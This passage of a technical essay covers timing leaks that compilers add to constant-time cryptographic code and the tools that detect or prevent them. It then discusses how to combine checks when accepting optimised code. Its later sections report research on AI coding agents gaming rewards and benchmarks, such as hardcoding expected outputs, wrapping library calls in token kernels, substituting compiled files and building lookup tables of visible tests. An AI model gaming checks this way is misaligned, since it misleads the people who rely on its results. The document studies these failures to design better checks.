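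In cr.yp.to's *Clang vs. Clang* (2024), Bernstein argues that compiler writers count an optimisation as a success if they can find any example that it speeds up. He expects the branch in Kyber to slow down more code than it speeds up. He also argues that compilers do little for the most heavily used code, because programmers already optimise it by hand. Kyber's hand-optimised version for recent x86 processors is about four times as fast as the compiled portable code.

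Library authors also have practical objections to inline assembly. They need a separate version for every type of processor, and the less common processors, where *Breaking Bad* found the most leaks, are the least likely to get one. A commenter on *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* also pointed out that LLVM has examined inline assembly since about 2010 and may replace some of it on x86, so using it doesn't completely prevent the compiler from changing the code.

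In the same discussion, the maintainer of PuTTY, a remote login program, asked for a way to mark variables as secret, so that the compiler would refuse to build code that leaks them. Trail of Bits had proposed a smaller change, a built-in selection function that optimisations must leave alone. That proposal was still under review in December 2025, according to its *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025).

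Bernstein considers separate assembly files the most convincing protection, particularly if they come with a machine-checked proof. Pornin thinks even assembly will eventually fail, because modern processors translate and rearrange instructions internally, and their makers don't publish how.

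## Keeping and checking constant-time behaviour

A compiler can introduce a timing leak that the source code doesn't have, so developers have to check the compiled program. Their methods range from simple time measurements to mathematical proofs. A proof gives stronger evidence than measurements, but only measurements reflect everything the real processor does.

### Timing two groups of runs

The tool dudect counts the processor cycles that each run takes. The tester sorts the runs into two groups whose secrets differ in some chosen way, and dudect tests whether the difference in average time is too large to be chance. For the token check in `total_payments`, the caller's guess stays the same. The stored token either starts with the same characters as the guess (`near`) or differs from the first character (`far`):

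```python
def timing_t(compare, guess, near, far, n):
    times = {near: [], far: []}
    for _ in range(2 * n):
        token = random.choice([near, far])
        start = time.perf_counter_ns()
        compare(guess, token)
        times[token].append(time.perf_counter_ns() - start)
    a, b = times[near], times[far]
    return (mean(a) - mean(b)) / sqrt(variance(a) / len(a)
                                      + variance(b) / len(b))
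```

The function picks a token at random for each run because the processor may slow down as it gets warmer. If all the `near` runs came first, that slowdown would look like a leak.

The last line calculates a statistic called Welch's t:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of each group's times and n is the number of runs in the group. Suppose the secret changes the average time by two cycles, and s is 100 cycles in both groups. With 10,000 runs per group, the denominator is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, so t is about 1.4. With a million runs per group, the denominator shrinks to about 0.14 and t is about 14.

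Testers usually report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, which happens by chance in about seven tests in a million. The shorter test would therefore miss the same two-cycle leak that the longer one would clearly detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

A low t is weak evidence that the code is safe. The test may have been too short, or the two groups may not differ in the part of the secret that leaks. Some leaks, such as the one in BearSSL's table lookup, also hardly change the total time. Welch's t compares only averages, so it can miss a leak that only makes the times more spread out. A newer tool, RTLF, compares several points in the two distributions and lets the tester choose the false-alarm rate.

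Timing tests also need a machine that is running little else, and they don't show which line of code causes a leak. But they can detect leaks that come from the processor itself, including some that checks of branches and memory addresses would miss. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) mentions an attack in which numbers with more 1 bits heated the processor enough to slow it down.

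### Marking the key as uninitialised memory

The memory checker Valgrind warns when a program branches on data that it never initialised, or uses such data to calculate an address. A tool called ctgrind uses this to find timing leaks by telling Valgrind to treat the key as uninitialised. TIMECOP packages the same method for testing many ciphers. A test looks roughly like this:

```c
poison(key, 32);                /* treat the key as uninitialised */
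sign(payment, key, signature);
unpoison(signature, 64);        /* the signature is public */
```

Valgrind tracks the key through copies and calculations. If the program builds a mask from a key bit, the mask counts as uninitialised too, but Valgrind gives no warning because nothing branches on it. If the compiler has turned the mask into a branch, Valgrind reports it. Constant-time behaviour is defined by comparing two runs with different keys, but Valgrind can find such a branch in one run because it tracks which values depend on the key.

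TIMECOP raises many false alarms. Adjonyo and colleagues checked some of its warnings by hand and found that 67% were not real violations. Some arose because a private key is often stored with public data, and the researchers had marked all of it as secret. Others came from branches that depend on the key in principle but always go the same way. Testers can avoid many of these warnings by marking only the secret parts and unmarking values that are safe to reveal.

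Rejection sampling also triggers warnings. It generates random numbers from a secret and discards the unsuitable ones, so the number of attempts varies. The variation is usually harmless, because the discarded numbers aren't used again and typically come from a hash that doesn't reveal the secret.

Valgrind checks only the code that runs, so it misses a leak that occurs only for unusual messages. The standard version also doesn't check for instructions whose duration varies, such as division, although TIMECOP's developers have recently added that check. Zhang and Barthe report in *CT-LLVM* that when a program looked up a table entry at a secret position and then branched on the result, ctgrind reported the lookup but not the branch. Developers should therefore run the test again after fixing each leak.

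### Comparing traces from different keys

Microwalk compares a compiled program's branches and memory addresses across runs with different keys, much as Schneider and colleagues did in *Breaking Bad*. It reports only differences that occurred, so it doesn't flag a branch that always goes the same way.

Microwalk's developers recommend testing with 16 random keys. That is twice as many as Schneider and colleagues used, but the chance of catching a branch that only one key in 1,000 takes is still about 1.6%. Microwalk also can't check code that none of the runs reached, and one leak can hide another. It handles only 64-bit programs, so it can't test the 32-bit builds in which compilers have often added leaks.

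Counting leaks is a poor way to compare the old and new builds, because one leaky instruction may become four if the compiler unrolls a loop four times. Geimer and Maurice solved this by using debugging information to trace each leaky instruction to its line of source code. A line that leaks only in the new build then helps to find the change that caused the leak.

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler tool that sorts the executed instructions into 13 types and compares how many of each type run with different secrets. It detected every leak in its developers' test programs. But a table lookup uses the same number of instructions whichever entry it reads, so the tool can't detect a lookup at a secret position. Any code that uses tables therefore needs another check as well.

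### Reasoning about many keys at once

Binsec/Rel2 also compares two runs with different keys, but it uses symbols in place of actual key values. At each branch and memory access in the compiled program, it asks a constraint solver whether any two keys could lead to a different outcome:

same public input AND different keys AND different branch or address

If the solver finds a solution, the tool reports the two keys, which the developer can use to reproduce the leak. If there is no solution anywhere, the program is constant-time up to a fixed number of instructions. The tool can find a branch that only one key in a billion would take, which random testing would almost certainly miss.

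Such proofs are hard to finish for real programs. Adjonyo and colleagues ran Binsec/Rel2 for up to 30 minutes on each implementation. Even with only one byte of the key treated as secret, it ran out of time or memory on every one. All the warnings the researchers checked by hand pointed to real violations, but the absence of a warning did not prove that an implementation was constant-time.

CT-LLVM is much faster because it doesn't run the program or use a solver. It is a plug-in for the LLVM compiler that follows each function's arguments through the code and checks whether they affect a branch, a memory address or a variable-time instruction. It treats all arguments as secret by default, so users don't have to mark the keys first.

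The plug-in works on LLVM's internal code before it becomes machine code, so it can't detect branches that LLVM adds at the last stage. To compensate, it also flags every `select` instruction with a secret condition. Some of these warnings are false alarms, because not every `select` becomes a branch. Zhang and Barthe found that all the known LLVM leaks they examined came from `select`, and the proof depends on this remaining true in future versions of LLVM.

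CT-LLVM took between 14 and 290 seconds to check each of nine cryptographic libraries. On average, it could fully analyse 36% of a library's functions and proved 61% of those constant-time, or roughly a fifth of all functions. The main obstacle was calls to functions whose code the plug-in didn't have access to. BearSSL has few such calls, and CT-LLVM could analyse 70% of its functions.

In an implementation of Kyber, the plug-in proved 30 of 41 functions constant-time in 5.5 seconds, leaving 11 that a developer could review by hand. Five of these used rejection sampling, four contained a `select`, one revealed only the length of its arrays, and the last was a false alarm.

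The plug-in has a second mode for functions it can't fully analyse. This mode treats functions whose code is unavailable to it as safe, so it can find leaks but can't prove that there are none.

### What four tools found in new signature schemes

The US standards institute NIST is choosing new digital signature schemes that quantum computers can't break. Adjonyo and colleagues tested 302 optimised versions that the candidates' developers had submitted. They used TIMECOP, Binsec/Rel2, dudect and RTLF, but didn't run every tool on every version.

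TIMECOP gave warnings for every implementation. After checking a selection of the alerts by hand, the researchers reported 26 problems to the developers:

| Developers' response | Problems |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 10 |
| Rejected | 9 |
| No answer | 2 |

Some developers rejected a report because they thought other random values in the calculation would stop an attacker from using the leak. Adjonyo and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could recover a key, so the 26 problems violate the constant-time rules but may not allow practical attacks.

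The tools disagreed a lot. These four schemes show how:

| Scheme | Places in the code flagged by TIMECOP | Places flagged by Binsec/Rel2 | dudect alerts | RTLF alerts | Problems accepted by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mirath | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| MAYO | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| CROSS | 15 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 2 |

In LESS and Mirath, the leaks the developers fixed came from memory addresses that depended on secrets. Such leaks may hardly change the total time, which could explain why dudect missed them. The timing tests were also fairly small, with about 100,000 runs per group. With that many runs, a two-cycle difference and a standard deviation of 100 cycles would give a t of about 4.47, just below the usual threshold. If signing takes longer and its times have a standard deviation of 10,000 cycles, the smallest difference that reaches the threshold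 is about 200 cycles.

The way the keys were grouped could also have hidden a leak. The researchers split random keys according to a single bit near the start, middle or end of the key, so a leak that depended on other bits could have affected both groups equally.

Checking branches and addresses with only one tool isn't enough. In MAYO's code, TIMECOP flagged one place and Binsec/Rel2 flagged five, and the developers accepted all of them as problems.

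### Why developers seldom use these tools

In 2022 Jancar and colleagues published a survey of people who write cryptographic software. According to Zhang and Barthe's summary, developers found tools for checking constant-time behaviour painful to install, and writing a test could take longer than reading through the code. Many tools depended on outdated software or gave results that were hard to interpret.

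A survey by Fourné and colleagues covered 27 cryptographic libraries and 49 tools. Developers of only 15 of the libraries used any of the tools, and together they used five. Eleven of the 15 used ctgrind. Its false alarms seem to put developers off less than a difficult set-up would, and a developer who has never tested for timing leaks could sensibly start with ctgrind.

Most tools also require the developer to choose which functions to test, so functions that nobody suspects go unchecked. Base64 decoding, which converts keys stored as text into binary data, usually looks up each character in a table. According to Zhang and Barthe, nobody had applied these tools to the decoding until 2021, when researchers found that most cryptographic libraries leaked information about keys through these lookups.

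### Turning off the harmful optimisations

Once a check has found a leak that the compiler added, the quickest remedy may be to turn off the optimisations responsible. Geimer and Maurice identified these options for Clang 18 and GCC 13:

| Compiler | Optimisation | Options that turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Clang | Replacing conditional moves with branches | `-mllvm --x86-cmov-converter=false` and `-mllvm --disable-cgp-select2branch=true` |
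| Clang | Moving a condition out of a loop | `-mllvm --unswitch-threshold=1` |
| Clang | Processing several items at once | `-fno-vectorize` |
| GCC | Moving a condition out of a loop | `-fno-unswitch-loops` |
| GCC | Skipping a test whose outcome is already known | `-fno-thread-jumps` |
| GCC | Copying the end of a loop into both sides of a branch | `-fno-split-paths` |

With these options, Microwalk found no leaks in any of the test programs whose source code was constant-time. The options can't repair a leak in the source code itself.

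In the benchmarks for BearSSL and Mbed TLS, programs ran 0.43% to 3.30% slower on average, depending on the library, the compiler and whether vectorisation stayed on. Geimer and Maurice call this negligible, but individual operations can differ widely from the average. The 3.30% figure is for BearSSL with all the Clang options, where the standard deviation between operations was 8.22 percentage points. A slowdown of more than 10% for a single operation would not be unusual, so developers should measure the operations they use most.

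The Clang options need to be used together, because turning off only vectorisation would bring back the branch in Kyber's `poly_frommsg` at `-O2` and `-O3`. Some of these options are undocumented, so a later version of Clang could change or remove them. The researchers tested only 64-bit x86, and even there they can't rule out leaks from other optimisations.

### A selection that the compiler must leave alone

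The built-in function that Trail of Bits proposed for Clang protects individual selections and leaves the other optimisations on. With it, the line in Kyber that chooses between 1665 and 0 would become:

```c
r[n] = __builtin_ct_select(bit, 1665, 0);
```

Clang would compile this to a conditional move or its equivalent on 64-bit x86 and Arm processors. On processors without a suitable instruction, it would use a mask and prevent later passes from simplifying it. Researchers at ETH Zürich are testing the function with the programs from *Breaking Bad*. Trail of Bits reports that the first results showed constant-time code at every optimisation level tested and little slowdown for most operations, but gives no detailed figures.

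The documentation proposed in Alexandre (2026), *Add `__builtin_ct_select` for constant-time selection*, guarantees that the machine code won't branch on the condition. Tatham (2025), commenting on a related patch, pointed out that the time taken must not depend on the two values either. He added that the guarantee can depend on the processor's settings. For example, some Arm processors have a mode called DIT (data-independent timing), and the program may need to run with it switched on.

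The function doesn't protect against timing leaks from memory addresses or divisions that depend on secrets, and developers have to rewrite every selection that handles a secret so that it calls the function. Trail of Bits plans similar functions for arithmetic.

LLVM's reviewers have been slow to accept the idea. Simon and Chisnall proposed a similar function in 2018, but it never became part of LLVM. In November 2025 one reviewer wrote that he was "still generally skeptical of this approach" (Friedman, 2025). On 15 May 2026 another reviewer suggested more tests (Arsenault, 2026), and a week later the function was still one of three unmerged patches in Alexandre's *Native ct.select support for ARM64*. The release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 don't list it among the changes to LLVM's internal language. Developers can check whether their compiler has the function with `__has_builtin(__builtin_ct_select)`,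 and keep a mask or assembly code for compilers that don't.

### Compilers with a proof

Barthe reports machine-checked proofs that the compiler for the cryptographic language Jasmin and a slightly modified version of CompCert preserve constant-time behaviour. Using Jasmin means rewriting code in a new language, while CompCert accepts ordinary C but with some loss of speed and a narrower choice of processors.

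An optimisation may change a program's trace, as long as two runs with matching traces in the source still match after compilation. In 2018 Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, gave a method for proving this:

1. Take two runs of the source program that differ only in their secrets and have the same trace.
2. Match each run with the corresponding run of the compiled program.
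3. Show that if the two compiled runs are at matching points, their next steps reveal the same branches and addresses and lead to matching points again.

The two compiled runs then have the same trace from start to finish. Barthe and colleagues applied the method to several common optimisations and checked the proofs with the Coq proof assistant. The method builds on the usual proof that the compiler gives correct results, so the developers of a verified compiler can add constant-time behaviour without redoing that proof.

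The proof covers only what its model assumes an attacker can observe. The usual model includes branches and memory addresses. Multiplications and divisions whose duration varies have to be added to it, and it omits instructions that a processor runs speculatively and then discards.

### A compiler that removes leaks

A compiler that preserves constant-time behaviour still needs constant-time source code. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) address this in the German project FreeSBee. The programmer marks the secrets, an analysis tool finds everything that may depend on them, and a modified CompCert removes the branches that do.

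If a loop compares a password one character at a time and returns at the first mismatch, the compiler changes it so that it always runs to the end and records whether there was a mismatch. When a branch depends on a secret, the new program runs both sides and keeps only the result it needs. The compiler rejects a loop that only a secret can end, because it has no public limit at which to stop.

Ganz and colleagues tried this on a door opener that decrypts messages with AES and runs on a small RISC-V processor. One function in the AES code finished early if a secret value was zero. The compiler removed that branch, and the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 cycles. Some tests still gave a t above 4.5, probably because the code read tables at secret positions, which affected the cache. The researchers then rewrote the table lookups to read every part of the table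 each time, after which no test exceeded 4.5.

This protection was expensive. The researchers also estimated the decryption time with a simple model in which most instructions take one cycle:

| Version | Estimated cycles |
|---|---|
| Original | 64,100 to 105,600 |
| Without secret-dependent branches | 200,100 |
| With protected table lookups too | 1,077,600 |

The final version takes at least ten times as long as the original. That may be acceptable for a door opener, but a busy server would need an AES implementation without tables. A second model, which allowed multiplication times to vary, still gave a range of times for the final version. The measurements showed no sign that this variation depended on the secrets, but they covered only one program on one processor.

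### Checking every build again

Each of these results applies to one compiled program. A different compiler, a new version of the same compiler, another optimisation option or another type of processor can bring a leak back. Zhang and Barthe found a text conversion in BoringSSL that developers had written to be constant-time, but Clang 14 added a branch to it when building for old 32-bit x86 processors. LLVM 18 didn't produce the `select` that had led to the branch.

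A compiler can also undo a security fix. wolfSSL's developers fixed a leak in their Base64 code by always reading two parts of the table and choosing the right value with a mask. LLVM turned the mask into a `select`, which became a branch when Zhang and Barthe forced Clang 18 to convert conditional moves. Normal builds may not contain that branch, but nothing in the source code prevents it.

Functions that the compiler adds need checking too. Barthe and colleagues mention an attack on elliptic-curve code that was constant-time as long as 64-bit multiplication was. The compiler added a multiplication function that ran faster for small numbers, so its timing revealed information about the secret.

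The test should therefore use the exact library file that users will get. With link-time optimisation, the compiler may optimise the library differently for the test program than for the real one, so the developer has to check the finished application. A Valgrind test or CT-LLVM is usually quick enough to run automatically for each supported compiler, but timing tests have to run on every type of processor that users have, with the same settings. For example, a test on an Arm processor with DIT switched on does not show whether a program is constant-time with DIT off.

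## Combining the checks into a decision

No single check covers every behaviour, so whoever approves an optimised program has to combine many results into one decision. A human reviewer does this for one change at a time. When developers train a coding model, their software does it for every attempt the model makes, so any gap in the rule for combining results affects what the model learns.

### Choosing and ordering the checks

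Every change should go through the build, the existing tests and the comparison harness, with both ordinary and damaged inputs. The other checks depend on what the change touches:

| If the change touches | Add |
|---|---|
| Stored results or postponed work | Sequences of calls with edits in between, and a long run that records memory use |
| Writes to disk | Simulated power failures |
| Error checks or cleanup | Injected faults, and a count of open files and held locks |
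| Floating-point arithmetic | A more precise reference, awkward sizes and extreme values |
| Threads, locks or shared data | ThreadSanitizer and controlled scheduling |
| Keys, passwords or tokens | A memory scan and a constant-time check of the compiled program |
| The compiler or its options | Every check above that applies to the program, since the source code doesn't show what changed |

One edit often belongs in several rows. A cache of parsed payments files, for example, is a stored result that several threads may share.

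Running quick checks first saves time because a change that fails one doesn't need the rest. Suppose a one-minute test run rejects 20% of changes and a one-hour crash test rejects 30%. Starting with the test run takes an average of 1 + 0.8 × 60 = 49 minutes per change, while starting with the crash test takes 60 + 0.7 × 1 = 60.7 minutes. If the checks fail independently, the quickest order is by running time divided by the share of changes each check rejects, lowest first. Human review usually takes the longest, so it comes last.

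### Why a failed check should be a veto

Suppose a team scores each new version of `total_payments`. It gives 10 points for each of the five behaviours that must match, plus 10 points for each multiple of the old speed:

| Version | Behaviours preserved | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rewrite | 5 of 5 | 1.5× | 50 + 15 = 65 |
| Rewrite without the log line | 4 of 5 | 3× | 40 + 30 = 70 |

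The version that breaks a guarantee wins. Raising the value of each behaviour to 100 points only moves the threshold, and the faulty version then wins if it is more than 11.5 times as fast as the original. With a veto, no speed-up can make up for the missing log line:

```python
def decide(checks, measure_speedup, minimum):
    unclear = []
    for name, check in checks:          # cheapest first
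        result = check()
        if result == "fail":
            return "reject: " + name
        if result == "unclear":
            unclear.append(name)
    if measure_speedup() < minimum:
        return "reject: too little gain"
    if unclear:
        return "review: " + ", ".join(unclear)
    return "accept"
```

If the team doesn't need the log line after all, it should amend the list of behaviour to preserve, so that the decision is recorded and doesn't depend on how fast one version ran.

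When any failed check is enough to reject a change, false alarms add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 1% of good changes, independently of one another, the rule rejects 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of good changes. Repeating a failed check on fresh measurements removes most false alarms caused by noise, but it doesn't help when the error recurs on every run, as happens when a tolerance is too tight for a correct kernel.

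The speed-up also needs checking. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran the expert patches from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times each. The patches were faster than the original code in every run for 91 of GSO's 102 tasks and 470 of SWE-fficiency's 498, but for only 48 of SWE-Perf's 140. The median change in running time on SWE-Perf was 0.03%, while the typical variation between runs was 1.41 percentage points. A team should therefore set the minimum gain it accepts well above the variation it sees when it times the old version against itself.

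### Rewards for training a coding model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on kernels for AMD graphics processors, gives a reward of 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for matching the reference output and up to 1.5 more for speed. A speed-up of s earns 0.375 × (log₂ s)², which reaches the 1.5 limit at s = 4.

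A correct kernel with no speed-up scores 1.4. If incorrect kernels could also get the speed bonus, one that ran four times as fast would score 1.9. Such a reward is safe only if incorrect kernels get no speed bonus, or if correctness adds more to the score than the largest bonus. Even then, a kernel with a data race can score the full 2.9 if its outputs match.

The developers of *iCoder-27B* (2026), a coding model, started with a reward that required correct numbers and the presence of a kernel written in Triton, a language for graphics processors. Their model learned to call the existing library from inside a token Triton wrapper, or to add a kernel that only copied its input. They then changed the reward to this:

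| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct and more than 1.05 times as fast | 1.0 |
| Correct | 0.5 |
| Compiles but gives wrong results | 0.2 |
| Doesn't compile | 0.05 |
| Detected exploit | 0 |

A detected exploit now scores lower than code that doesn't compile. But the first exploit check wrongly rejected any kernel that left work to the library, although KernelBench allows solutions that replace only some of the operations. The developers now apply that check only to tasks that forbid library calls.

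*MusaCoder* (2026) describes a similar reward that also treats an implausibly large speed-up as a failure. This is sensible in training, where losing an occasional good attempt does little harm, but a human reviewer should investigate a surprising speed-up before rejecting it.

Exploits are a particular problem on tasks that are too hard for the model. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the exploit may then be the only attempt with a positive reward, and that normalisation strengthens its effect. Many training methods subtract the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. If an exploit earns 1 and the other 15 attempts in its group earn 0, its normalised reward is about 3.9. On an easier task where nine of 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets about 0.9.

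Kevin's developers switched to a stronger base model and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations. But training against exploits doesn't always remove them. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports that about 10% of an earlier trained model's kernels on KernelBench's single-operation tasks were still exploits.

Training for speed can make a model's solutions correct less often, even when incorrect code earns no speed bonus. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. When they rewarded correctness alone, 46.9% of its solutions were correct, and 20.6% were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions. When they rewarded correct solutions for a shorter average running time, the share that were correct fell to 43.1%, while the share that were both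 correct and fast rose only to 21.7%.

They got much better results by rewarding solutions that ranked in the fastest 30% of human ones, with a training method adapted to noisy timings. Correctness stayed at about 47%, and the share of solutions that were both correct and in the faster half rose to 31.3%. They also moved the timing to separate machines, because the rank of unchanged code shifted by an average of 41.2 percentage points between runs on the training machines. *CUDA Agent* (2026) also reports that fixed rewards for reaching speed targets produced faster kernels than a reward equal to the measured speed-up, with similar correctness.

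### What happens when tests and speed alone decide

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) added HackDetector to GSO, the benchmark that accepts a patch if it passes output tests and reaches 95% of the expert's speed. HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a set of criteria, has it judge several times whether the model's patch games the benchmark, and takes the majority answer.

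On average, it judged 30% of the models' attempts to be reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests stopped only about two in five. The speed requirement filtered out many of the rest.

These figures count all kinds of gaming: models tampered with the evaluation, stored the results of repeated calls, fitted their code to the test inputs and deleted features. A deleted feature changes what the program does, but a stored result may not, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often a patch changed side effects. The figure also depends on GPT-5's judgement. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand, which helps reduce false alarms but doesn't find hacks that the detector missed.

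In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked seven combinations of AI model and agent software to speed up 12 slow C programs. They ran hidden correctness tests, then audited suspicious results by reading the code and the record of the agent's actions. One agent had studied how the test program called the code and tailored it to those calls. Others produced the expected answers without doing the calculation, or substituted a different compiled file.

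One of the discarded results was a speed-up of 492.8 times. Cui and colleagues re-ran the affected tasks with instructions that banned the shortcuts, and no replacement result exceeded 13.1 times. The replacements came from new attempts, so they show what an agent could achieve without the shortcuts but don't measure how much of the original speed-up was real. One expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and the audit didn't cover every run.

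As with caches, whether a change counts as optimisation or gaming depends on how people will use the program. Cui and colleagues' test is whether the speed-up remains when someone replaces the benchmark's data with equivalent data. A reviewer can easily try this on any suspicious change.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compared agents' scores on visible evaluations with their scores on hidden ones. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. The share was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. These figures include solutions that merely failed to generalise, so they don't show how often an agent set out to cheat or broke the program.

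### AI models as judges of behaviour

A reviewer can ask an AI model whether a change preserves behaviour, without running the code. The two refactoring studies cited earlier for their definitions of preserved behaviour also measured how well this works.

In Gheyi and colleagues' Java study, GPT-5.4 caught 38 of the 41 refactorings that changed behaviour. An answer counted as a catch only if it included a test that compiled with both versions and gave different results. Over five runs, the model made 20 errors on these cases. In ten it classified the behaviour as unchanged, in four it wrongly predicted a compilation error, and in six its test didn't compile or didn't show the difference.

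The main set of examples contained only faulty refactorings, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. In a separate set of 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged two. Both times it wrote a test that used a special Java feature to reach a field that ordinary callers weren't meant to use.

Results may well be worse on real projects, because the faulty examples averaged about 11 lines and came from public bug reports that the models may have seen in training. Results also depended heavily on the setting that controls randomness. With it at zero, GPT-5.4 caught only 58.5% of the behaviour changes.

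Oliveira and colleagues tested a small model, gpt-oss-20b, on 217 refactorings of a real Python library, 64 of which an expert judged to have changed behaviour. The model caught 91% of those 64, and 67% of its alarms were right, which means it raised about 29 false alarms among the 153 safe changes, or 19%. One of the changes it missed had moved a value into a new function but defined that function below the line that called it, so the program failed as soon as it loaded.

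The larger GPT-5.2 caught all 64 but also flagged 133 of the 153 changes that the expert considered safe. Many of these warnings were about code outside the edit. For example, it flagged a refactoring that added a method because a subclass might already have a method with the same name. The expert had seen only the edited lines, so some of the 133 may be real risks. To determine what matters, a judge needs the list of behaviour to preserve and access to the callers.

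Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when bad changes are rare. Suppose 5% of changes are bad, and a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bad changes | 45 | 5 |
| 950 good changes | 47.5 | 902.5 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 alarms, or 49%, are right. For a share b of bad changes, a catch rate r and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct alarms is

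r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the Python study, 67% of the alarms were right, but only because 29% of the changes were bad. If 5% were bad and gpt-oss-20b's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in five would be right. With GPT-5.4's error rates from the Java study, 55% would be right, but its false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on two false alarms in 50. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, in which case only about a quarter of the alarms would be right.

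An alarm should therefore lead to a test. As in the Java study, the judge can write one that the harness runs on both versions. If the test finds a difference that the list doesn't allow, the change fails. If it finds no such difference, a person should look at the alarm. The judge missed five bad changes, so the other checks should still run when it raises no alarm.

### What a proof of equivalence adds

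Tests cover the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof covers every input that its model allows. LLVM's developers use a tool called Alive2 to check small compiler rewrites. It turns the old and new code into logical formulas and has a solver look for an input on which the new code breaks the rules. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state those rules, which define a relation called refinement, as follows:

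- If the old code does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an invalid result such as a forbidden overflow, the new code may return any value but must not do anything immediately undefined.
- Otherwise, the new code must return the same value and must not do anything immediately undefined.

Alive2 checks one size of integer at a time and follows loops only for a fixed number of passes. It can also run out of time. For example, dividing x by y, dropping the remainder and multiplying by y never gives more than x, but Alive2 couldn't prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

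Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, proved it in under six minutes. Trivet states the theorem in the language of the proof assistant Lean, fills in the routine steps and uses GPT-5.5 to generate the rest. Lean then checks every step, and Trivet rejects the proof if the model has changed the theorem or left a gap. These checks prevent a mistake by the model from making a wrong rewrite count as proved, though it can still waste time.

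Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites in a test set and found counterexamples for 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Many of its proofs cover every integer size at once. But on the 15 easiest valid rewrites, Trivet typically took about eight minutes, while Alive2 took less than a second each, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

Trivet handles only integer calculations, not memory or floating-point arithmetic. It accepts code with a loop only if the optimised version has no loops. Like CrossHair, it therefore suits small calculations inside a larger program.

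One of Liao and colleagues' examples shows why the proof doesn't cover timing. The old code finds n / (a × b) by dividing n by a, then subtracting b repeatedly and counting the subtractions. The new code divides n once by a × b. The proof shows that both return the same number for every allowed input, however many times the loop runs. The old loop takes longer when the answer is larger, but the refinement rules compare only returned values and undefined behaviour, so the branch that Clang added to Kyber is also correct under them.

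The rules don't require the new code to be faster, either. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to add new rewrites to LLVM. They accepted a result only if Alive2 found it correct and a separate tool estimated that the code hadn't become slower. The agents' most common mistakes included rewrites that were too narrow and misuse of LLVM's own rules, and the existing tests rarely exposed these. Xu and colleagues left inconclusive results out of their analysis. A team deciding on a real change can't ignore them, and should keep the old version until another check or a reviewer settles the question.

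### What happens when a model optimises against a check

A check is most informative about code that wasn't written to pass it. Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts contain a fault that the check misses. In 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one contains such a fault is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the fault also makes the code run faster, an agent that keeps its fastest accepted version will probably keep the faulty one.

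In the ICLR study, the share of cases in which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% at 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% at 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced this share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench tests, but it gave no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse.

In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), agents build whole programs from a written description. The tests they can see cover single features, and the hidden tests combine those features. On one task, an agent first wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search software chose it because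 its visible score was higher.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, the features worked separately but not together. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. More visible tests can therefore help, but hidden tests are still needed.

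Optimising for a score doesn't always lead to more gaming of the tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software and were selected by score. On kernel tasks not used for selection, later versions gamed the tests less often than earlier ones. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites had caused the improvement.

Hidden tests work only while their details stay hidden. If an agent learns after each attempt whether it passed and then tries again, it can gradually fit its code to these tests too. It is safer to run the hidden tests once, on the final version, and replace them if their details get out. The agent should still be told every requirement in advance. For `total_payments`, it should be told that the log must stay the same, but not which files and damaged lines the hidden test uses. Like the harness, hidden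 tests need to record all the behaviour on the list.

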